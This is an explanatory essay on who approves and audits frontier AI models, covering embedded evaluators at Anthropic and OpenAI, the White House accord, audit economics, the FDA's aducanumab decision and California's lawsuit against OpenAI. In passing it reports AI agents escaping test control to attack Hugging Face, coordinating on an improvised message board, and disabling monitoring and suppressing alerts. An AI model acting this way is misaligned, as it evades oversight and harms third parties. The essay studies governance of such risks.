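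Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic had just gone public, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that its shares were up 8%. Other news may have moved the price, but Anthropic's officers have not yet had to defend a delay to shareholders losing money because of it.

Anthropic also decides for itself when the delay has achieved its purpose. Amodei said that he might extend it if the safety work was not good enough by January, so the company both sets the standard and judges whether it has been met. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company is also introducing a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. This is less than a quarter as long as the pause Amodei wants for everyone. UA.News reports that he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, apparently for the same purpose.

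### Two signatures and one set of interests

Two named officers can decide faster than a committee that meets every few months. If a model they approved caused a disaster, investigators would also know whose judgement to examine first.

But the second signature mainly protects against mistakes about the facts. Suppose Amodei and McCandlish both correctly estimate that a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. If they apply the 9% limit that suited the company in the earlier example, both will approve, although the public's limit was 1%. Neither has made an error that the other could catch. Both are co-founders and presumably own a lot of Anthropic's shares, so their views of an acceptable risk are probably not very far apart.

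Amodei would dispute that the company's interests decide the matter. When the critic Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic's failings, including the abandoned promise to pause, Amodei replied with a list of choices that hurt the company, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting export controls. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that these choices hurt it a good deal, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is some evidence that the present officers have good intentions, but little evidence about their successors, who would hold the same powers under the same policy.

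Anthropic doesn't present approval by two officers as the best arrangement. In its policy, it recommends that a laboratory past the research threshold have controls strong enough to stop even its chief executive from getting around the rules on how people may use its models, yet Anthropic's own chief executive helps decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Anthropic also says that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to let third parties determine which laboratories must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough.

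## Outside assessors inside the laboratories

When Anthropic's two officers approve a model, outsiders may comment but have no vote. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". They would verify that Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. That day, Altman called the idea "great" and wrote that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026).

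Neither man offered the evaluators a veto. Assessors can find out what a model does and how well its safeguards work and still have no power to stop it from going ahead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as tests that confirm safety claims or add evidence for them, which leaves the decision with the company. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that the safeguards worked, but the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

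An assessor who has no veto can still influence the decision, but this depends heavily on being free to publish. With the 9% limit from the earlier example, a company could accept an assessor's finding that a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm and still release it. If the report is public, a company that ignores it risks bearing more of the loss from a disaster, because everyone would know it had been warned. If this raised the company's share of the loss from a tenth to a half, its limit would fall to about 2% and it would hold the model back.

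### METR's staff at Anthropic

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries details of the architecture could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

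Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The two had tried a similar arrangement in March, when METR (2026) read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage and published its opinion of Anthropic's redactions.

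These terms are better than assessors usually get. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could post it. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets, and that Anthropic had become more open during the talks. Anthropic still keeps more control over its other evaluators. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Some others will be able to publish without approval but won't have an employee's access, and so far only METR has both.

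Working inside a laboratory could make an assessor's criticism better informed and more useful. Under Anthropic's ordinary procedure, comments from outside reviewers could arrive five weeks after the officers had approved a report. An assessor who works near the report's writers can object while it is still a draft. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei is also quoted as expecting embedded evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Outsiders who have only a finished model to test can't check this.

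Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it is doing, while METR can only report. Anthropic also chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner. Anthropic says that evaluators should own no part of the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but even an evaluator who meets that condition needs the company's permission to continue.

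### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, collected the terms from the companies' announcements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Duration | Access and limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; conversations with approved staff |
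| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | A first phase covering that run | Samples of the model at different stages, its transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks | Selected models, test results and safety case documents; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | A continuing collaboration | Models and internal systems; findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

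Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's safeguards, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because if OpenAI can't detect a model's plans, it might have missed attempts. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so Apollo may find the fourth claim the most difficult to support.

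METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, including an analysis of internal incidents, but OpenAI states in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. That limit could matter a great deal, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, which an assessor confined to one training run might never have looked at. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another, broader assessment of the company's monitors, but not on what it will cover.

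Unlike the others, Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI find and fix faults, and will publish some of what they learn. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little reason to trust OpenAI's judgement about them.

Apollo's rules on publication are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions. It may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

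The rules are stricter for anything an employee tells the team. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and there are no logs, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't publish what the engineer said.

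There is good reason to want confirmation, since an assessor who published every unchecked secondhand story would sometimes be wrong. Sutskever's 2023 memo, for example, included a secondhand story about Altman that Sutskever had never checked. But an assessor could also publish such a story and label it as unconfirmed, as journalists do. Under the agreed rule, OpenAI can keep an employee's account out of the report whenever that account is the only evidence.

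In many cases, OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, which would probably make an engineer hesitate to raise a complaint about her manager.

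### Whether this is what Altman promised

thezvi welcomes the agreements, since OpenAI chose credible partners and, in his view, nobody was forcing it to act. He objects that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. The assessments are short pilots, the assessors can talk only to some of the staff, and none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. His most important complaint is that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list.

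The omission of Slack matters because employees tell one another about problems there before anyone writes a report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also stressed the value of conversations with employees. "They tell you what you're missing", she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An assessor who receives only the documents it requests has to know what to request. In May, an OpenAI team had seen the agents' improvised message board without understanding it. An outsider would probably not have thought to ask for documents about a message board, but might have recognised the danger from reading that team's discussions.

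thezvi also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. They think the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. One recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's public promise. By thezvi's account, OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

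OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It told the US radio network NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time", and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Starting small is reasonable, because the assessors get access to source code and unreleased models, and a leak could help hackers as well as rivals. OpenAI has also loosened its control somewhat since June, when it had to approve what METR wrote. But it announced the agreements as support for its commitments under a White House accord, and thezvi points out that it didn't mention Altman's promise, which it could easily have done if it still meant to keep it.

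OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It will be a better test because Transluce would receive information on how test results affect release decisions, so it could examine how OpenAI decides as well as what its models do. The public still doesn't know who approved GPT-6 Astra, so this could be the most valuable of all the assessments if Transluce is allowed to publish what it learns.

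In December, thezvi wrote that Anthropic hasn't fully kept its own promise either, since neither company gives evaluators everything an employee would see. He thinks this is partly because even a well-meaning company has to protect its intellectual property. But the gap is much smaller at Anthropic, where METR can talk to most of the staff and publish without approval.

### The White House accord

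The accord that OpenAI cited dates from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. In one page, it commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
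- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, though it notes that governments might later turn its measures into law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree on the tests with it. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which would at least make the companies' audits easier to compare.

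The external auditor's task is to determine whether controls are "operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests operates as intended if the company intended it to block 90%. The auditor could therefore approve the filter without considering whether 90% is enough.

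The board committee has more responsibility, since it must make sure that somebody fixes the problems, but this doesn't give it the power to stop a release. How independent a committee can be also depends on its board. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he can replace directors who displease him. OpenAI already had a board committee with the power to halt a release, so the external assessments were the bigger change there.

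### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, a state in western India (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state required such plants to have their pollution audited, but each plant hired its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the customer.

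The researchers picked about half of the plants at random for a new system. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were usually higher. Under the new rules, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, this would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

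A fall of 80% would cut the rate at which the judge in the earlier example passes unsafe systems from 20% to 4%, as much as adding a second, independent judge with a veto. But this assumes that all the judge's errors come from wanting to please the company. The auditors in Gujarat could have measured the pollution correctly and often had reason not to. Even an honest AI assessor may miss a model's faults because the tests are poor. If poor tests caused half of the judge's errors, the same reform would lower the rate only to 12%.

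AI companies choose their own assessors, as the plants did, so the same conflict of interest probably exists. An AI assessor who publishes a harsh report risks losing access even if no money is involved. A central fund would remove only the financial part of the problem. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and enough access. If a law or an industry body granted access, a laboratory could no longer punish an assessor by withdrawing it.

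Random assignment would be much harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could take the same kinds of readings. Only a few laboratories build the most powerful models, and only a few organisations can assess them. Those organisations aren't interchangeable, since Goodfire studies the insides of models while Transluce examines the quality of evaluations. A laboratory might also resist giving its secrets to an assessor it hadn't chosen, especially one that had just worked for a rival. A lottery between two or three qualified teams might still be possible for common tasks, such as checking how a monitor performs.

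Methods for assessing AI are also less settled than those for measuring smoke. Two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, and a legal limit defines what is too high. AI assessors have neither a standard instrument nor an agreed limit. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, a group launched in January 2026, has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. These levels describe how thorough an audit is, but they don't supply the tests.

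METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates the difficulty. Mother Jones reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people. The agents in the attack had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and three people reading one a minute for eight hours a day would have needed about 49 days. If the assessors' AI tools tend to overlook the same things as the company's monitors, the outside review is likely to share the monitors' errors.

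Rechecking is the part laboratories could adopt most easily. A second team could regrade a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the first team's verdicts. Disagreement would show how far the conclusions depended on who did the grading, though it wouldn't prove dishonesty. Rechecking would also give the first team a reason to be careful.

These changes might not make companies behave better. The plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because a state regulator received the audits and could punish the worst offenders. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random assignment, the central payment and the repeated measurements each contributed. A laboratory that introduced only one of them, with no regulator reading the results, shouldn't expect the same improvement.

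### Auditors on the payroll

A laboratory can also employ its own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. The auditors report directly to the board, so managers can't easily suppress their findings. The head of internal audit proposes what to examine, starting with the greatest risks, and the board approves the plan. Listed companies, banks and public bodies already have internal audit departments.

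Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. Model-level auditors check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how a model behaves. System-level auditors check the software and procedures around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level auditors examine who may approve a release, who can override a safety rule, and whether warnings reach the people with authority to act. Findings about a model go out of date fastest because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards, while governance changes slowly and costs the least to audit.

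Governance is also where internal auditors could help most, because their profession already has methods for auditing it. Suppose that staff fail to pass on one in five serious alerts to the people who should decide about them. An auditor who traces 20 serious alerts has a 99% chance of finding at least one such failure (1 − 0.8^20). No test of a model's honesty is as simple or as reliable. An audit like this at OpenAI before June might have revealed that responders were not required to tell the Safety Advisory Group about agents behaving suspiciously in a test. It would also have checked whether the company follows its own procedures, which thezvi says the four assessments did not do.

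Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would miss two releases out of three. They also consider quarterly, continuous and ad hoc audits, but frequent audits take up the time of the safety staff whose work is being checked. Apollo's assessment could also fall behind, since at that rate OpenAI could release another model before the four months are over.

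Internal auditors can see more than most outsiders, and giving them access carries less risk of leaks. But the company pays their salaries, and they are only as independent of management as the board is. At OpenAI, where the boards overlap, an internal auditor who thought a release had been a mistake could be reporting to people who had supported it. The auditor's report would also normally stay inside the company, which would make it easier to ignore.

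Gomez and colleagues therefore present internal audit as an addition to outside evaluation. They favour a mixed arrangement in which the company's head of audit brings in outside specialists and gives each the access their task requires. The company would still control who came in. An embedded assessor could reduce that control by reading the internal audit reports, which would show where company staff had found weaknesses, and choosing for itself which to investigate.

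## Governments as approvers: drug approval and AI law

METR can report what it finds inside Anthropic, but it can't stop a release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a new medicine off the market, because companies need its approval before they can sell it. People who want governments to license AI models often cite drug approval as a precedent.

### How the FDA divides the work

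A drug company runs and pays for its own trials. FDA staff then review the results. Doctors consider what the drug does for patients, and statisticians check whether the data support the company's claims. In a difficult case, the FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to vote on questions that the agency has written. The agency generally follows the committee's advice but doesn't have to, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce. An FDA official then decides whether to approve the drug.

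Under this system a company can't approve its own drug, whereas AI laboratories approve their own models. But the outside experts only advise the FDA, and in the case the House committees investigated, the agency approved a drug that none of them had recommended.

### The vote on aducanumab

Biogen developed the drug aducanumab, later sold as Aduhelm, to remove amyloid plaque, a protein deposit found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 it stopped two large trials, Study 301 and Study 302, because an independent committee monitoring the data had concluded they were unlikely to succeed.

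Two months later Billy Dunn, the director of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, discussed the results with Biogen's head of research at a conference and suggested a formal meeting. Biogen thought further analysis might still show a benefit. FDA staff and the company formed a working group to examine the data and had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. By then Biogen was arguing that Study 302 had succeeded, although Study 301 had not.

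The advisory committee met on 6 November 2020. Members could answer yes, no or uncertain, according to FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020). The counts below come from Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee's Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

| Question, in brief | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
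| Is Study 302, considered without Study 301, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier trial, Study 103, support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the disease process in the brain? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the results, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Leaving out Study 301 makes the evidence for the drug look much stronger. Suppose an effective drug succeeds in 90% of trials and a useless one in 2.5%. One success then multiplies the odds that the drug works by 36, but one success and one failure together multiply them by only about 3.7. Biogen had also stopped both trials early and reanalysed the data afterwards, which makes a false success more likely. Members answering the first question had to ignore the strongest reason for doubt, yet only one of the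 eleven voted yes.

The members had all read a briefing document that the FDA and Biogen had written together. The agency had previously used joint documents only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. This time its own statisticians had doubts, and the House committees concluded that the document didn't adequately represent their views. The members still voted against the application, so it would be hard to attribute their verdict to the briefing.

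### Approval by another route

In April 2021 an internal FDA council also responded unfavourably to ordinary approval. The agency then turned to accelerated approval, which allows it to approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as the amount of plaque that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA spent about three weeks considering accelerated approval, after nine months considering ordinary approval.

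Senior FDA officials met on 26 April. BioPharma Dive reported that supporters of accelerated approval for Biogen's drug Aduhelm included Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, and Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre. Only Sylvia Collins, the head of biostatistics, did not support it. One of her statisticians, Tristan Massie, had recommended against approval. According to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*, the agency overruled them both and approved the drug on 7 June.

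That day Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, explained the decision to the committee's chair. He acknowledged the vote of 10 against and 1 uncertain, and wrote that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval because the meeting had concentrated on clinical benefit. Strictly speaking, the FDA had not contradicted the vote, because the committee had found that the trials did not show that the drug helped patients, and the FDA approved it for removing plaque. No committee member had voted "no" on whether it did that. But the approval also depended on the claim that removing plaque would probably help patients, and the FDA had never asked the committee about that claim. An agency can get around an advisory vote quite easily if it can change the question after the vote.

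Dunn signed the approval letter to Biogen. The Hospitalist reported that Stein and Cavazzoni had each written a memo agreeing with the decision, but Dunn didn't need the agreement of the advisory committee or the statisticians. He had suggested the meeting that revived the application, and staff had then worked on the data with Biogen for a year. The FDA had therefore given the final signature to someone with a developer's reasons for wanting the project to succeed, though this doesn't show that he was biased.

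The officials had a serious argument. Stein wrote that patients with a fatal disease were "desperate for treatments", and the FDA had approved nothing new for Alzheimer's since 2003. It is reasonable to accept more uncertainty when the alternative is worse. How much to accept is a question of values, on which statisticians have no special authority. But whether less plaque means slower decline is a factual question, and the patients' need for a treatment is not evidence about it.

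In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai reported that lecanemab, another drug that removes plaque, had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. The FDA's reliance on plaque looks more reasonable now than it did in 2021, but the trial of lecanemab can't show that aducanumab works.

### After the approval

Three members of the advisory committee resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the decision "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

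The FDA had required another trial to confirm the benefit, but gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete it. Several large medical centres, insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer the drug. Medicare, which Biogen expected to cover more than 85% of the intended patients, agreed to pay only for people in approved studies. Biogen had set the price at $56,000 a year and hoped for peak revenue of as much as $18 billion a year, but the drug earned $3 million in 2021. In January 2024 the company announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, which left the benefit unconfirmed.

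Buyers acted as a second check after the regulator approved the drug. This would work less well for AI, because the people a model harms often didn't choose to use it. For example, Hugging Face had no say in the test whose agents attacked it.

In an internal review dated 30 May 2021, eight days before it approved the drug, the FDA found nothing improper in its early contacts with Biogen. But it concluded that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that a joint document was inappropriate when FDA offices disagreed. The House committees were harsher, partly because they found 66 calls and substantive emails that the FDA had not properly recorded. They recommended better records and a protocol for joint briefing documents, which would help future investigators but would not have changed who made the decision.

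Even so, the public knows far more about this decision than about OpenAI's approval of GPT-6 Astra. It knows how the outside experts voted, which officials objected, who agreed in writing and who sent the approval letter. OpenAI has published no such details about Astra. A licensing law would be useful for that reason alone, even if the regulator sometimes made the wrong decision.

### What governments can already do about a model

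Neither European Union law nor any of the main US state laws requires a company to get approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model. Governments have other powers, some of them strong.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers of any AI law. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, require the company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a company doesn't need the Commission's permission before it starts selling a model.

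The US government has shown that it can suspend access to a model without an AI law. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes how an export control directive of 12 June 2026 effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why it now considered the model safe.

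State laws are more modest. Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. How much the audits add will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it did in Gujarat. California's SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks, but they must publish and follow them, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

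### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A government can also wait until something goes wrong and then ask a court to judge it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The case relies on two laws that apply to any business, one against unfair competition and the other against public nuisances, which are activities that harm a whole community or a considerable number of people.

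The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested experimental models under strict control. According to the complaint, the company deliberately removed safeguards for its tests, ran dangerous models in an environment with known kinds of weakness, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

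OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The suit also cites more recent problems. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta pointed out that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. This matters because OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring during training.

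The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, return money it acquired unfairly, and pay $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, the company and its nonprofit. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the penalty would be $5 billion. The order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than either penalty, because it might determine how the company may test its models.

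OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would continue to work with the attorney general's office. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), but that is not an admission that it broke the law. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

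The suit has one advantage over most proposals for licensing releases because it concerns what happened during development. If it goes ahead, the state could also demand documents and testimony under oath, whereas OpenAI's outside assessors depend on what the company agrees to show them. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's board in 2023 came from a lawsuit.

This approach is weak because it comes late. California sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. That delay may be acceptable for a stolen password, which the victim can change, but not for irreversible harm. The nuisance claim would also require a judge to decide whether the potential harm from OpenAI's tests outweighs their social value. This is partly the normative question about acceptable risk, and the judge would have to answer it for one company's past conduct, without a general standard for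 AI tests.

### The case for approval before release

Sexton argues that the US should require a review of the most powerful models before release and block any that fail. His main argument is that voluntary review can't be relied on. Laboratories can currently submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, but they can stop whenever they like.

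Sexton also argues that the government already has a veto and uses it badly. The directive against Fable 5 followed a tip from a company, not a systematic comparison of models, and he doubts that the government would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way. On this view, the choice is between a veto that follows published rules and one that depends on who contacts the White House. This is a strong reply to people who oppose licensing because they don't want officials deciding which models reach the public.

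His comparison with other industries is weaker. Sexton writes that the US vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Medicines and nuclear plants do need approval, but American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government can order a recall if they don't. AI law in Europe and California already looks somewhat like the system for cars. The comparison leaves open whether a powerful model should be regulated like a car or like a drug. That depends on how much damage the model could do before a recall, which could be severe if it can break into well-protected computer systems.

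Sexton suggests that CAISI could do the reviews itself, or that the government could license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to do them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, takes the second approach. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a release, whether the model should be blocked. A model could go on sale simply because no auditor had raised an alarm. The laboratories would also pay the auditors, as the plants did in Gujarat.

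He wants oversight to continue throughout development and reviewers to help coordinate good practice. That would have been useful at OpenAI in June 2026. But it could also recreate the FDA's difficulty with aducanumab, since officials who have spent a year helping a company improve a model may come to see it as partly theirs. A regulator could reduce this risk by having one team work with the laboratory and another decide on approval.

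### Expertise, delay and political pressure

CAISI's budget is $15 million a year. If five laboratories each released a major model every 110 days, CAISI would have about 17 models to review a year, with less than $1 million for each even if it spent its whole budget on reviews. Sexton wants a budget of at least $100 million, or about $6 million per model. However, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that legislators and regulators will be short of time, attention and technical competence even if they have all the money they need.

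A licensing system with a weak reviewer would block many safe AI systems. In the earlier example, two independent judges who each erred 20% of the time passed 4% of unsafe systems and blocked 36% of safe ones. If the laboratory still erred 20% of the time but the government erred 40% of the time, together they would pass 8% of unsafe systems and block 52% of safe ones. The public would still be much better protected than if the laboratory decided alone, since it would then pass 20% of unsafe systems.

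Delay is a related problem. The FDA took eleven months to decide on aducanumab after Biogen completed its application, long enough for a laboratory releasing a model every 110 days to finish three. Sexton acknowledges that government agencies can take years, and wants decisions on models to be time-limited and reversible. A law would also have to specify what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. If the model could then go on sale, an understaffed agency would let models through without examining them. If it couldn't, the government could block every new model by cutting the agency's budget.

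Political pressure could make a regulator too strict or too lenient. Sexton warns that future administrations, "not to mention the current one", could use authority over releases for purposes other than safety. He thinks private auditors might be better insulated, but under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would still give the order. Governments may also be too lenient with companies that bring in money. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, but the state's attorney general is separately elected and doesn't have to balance the budget.

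Another objection is that an American licensing law would not bind laboratories abroad. If it slowed American companies, a foreign rival might release an equally dangerous model first. Sexton's proposal would cover any laboratory that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, so foreign companies would have no advantage in that market. They could still release models elsewhere, or publish weights that people could download anywhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan are uncertain how large any American lead is and which rules would erode or protect it. The objection is also weaker for rules that protect against a laboratory's own failures, because detecting escaped AI agents, for example, doesn't put an American company behind its foreign rivals.

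### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that a law should apply to companies, not to particular models. A company can make an AI model more dangerous after release by connecting it to new tools, weakening its monitoring or giving it more computing time to work on each problem, so a certificate that the model was safe on the day of release could soon be out of date. This is less of a problem for drugs, because manufacturers don't usually do anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

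Defining which models need review is also difficult. A California bill from 2024, SB 1047, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. The governor vetoed it. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers by spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A law could instead apply to any model found to have dangerous abilities, but then a company could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

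They propose instead a rule covering any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. Legislators can track a company's spending more easily than its models' technical details, and a high threshold would leave small companies alone. The rules could cover everything the company does, including how it guards its secrets, vets new employees and uses models internally. Such rules would have applied to OpenAI's hacking tests in June 2026, although OpenAI was not about to release the models involved.

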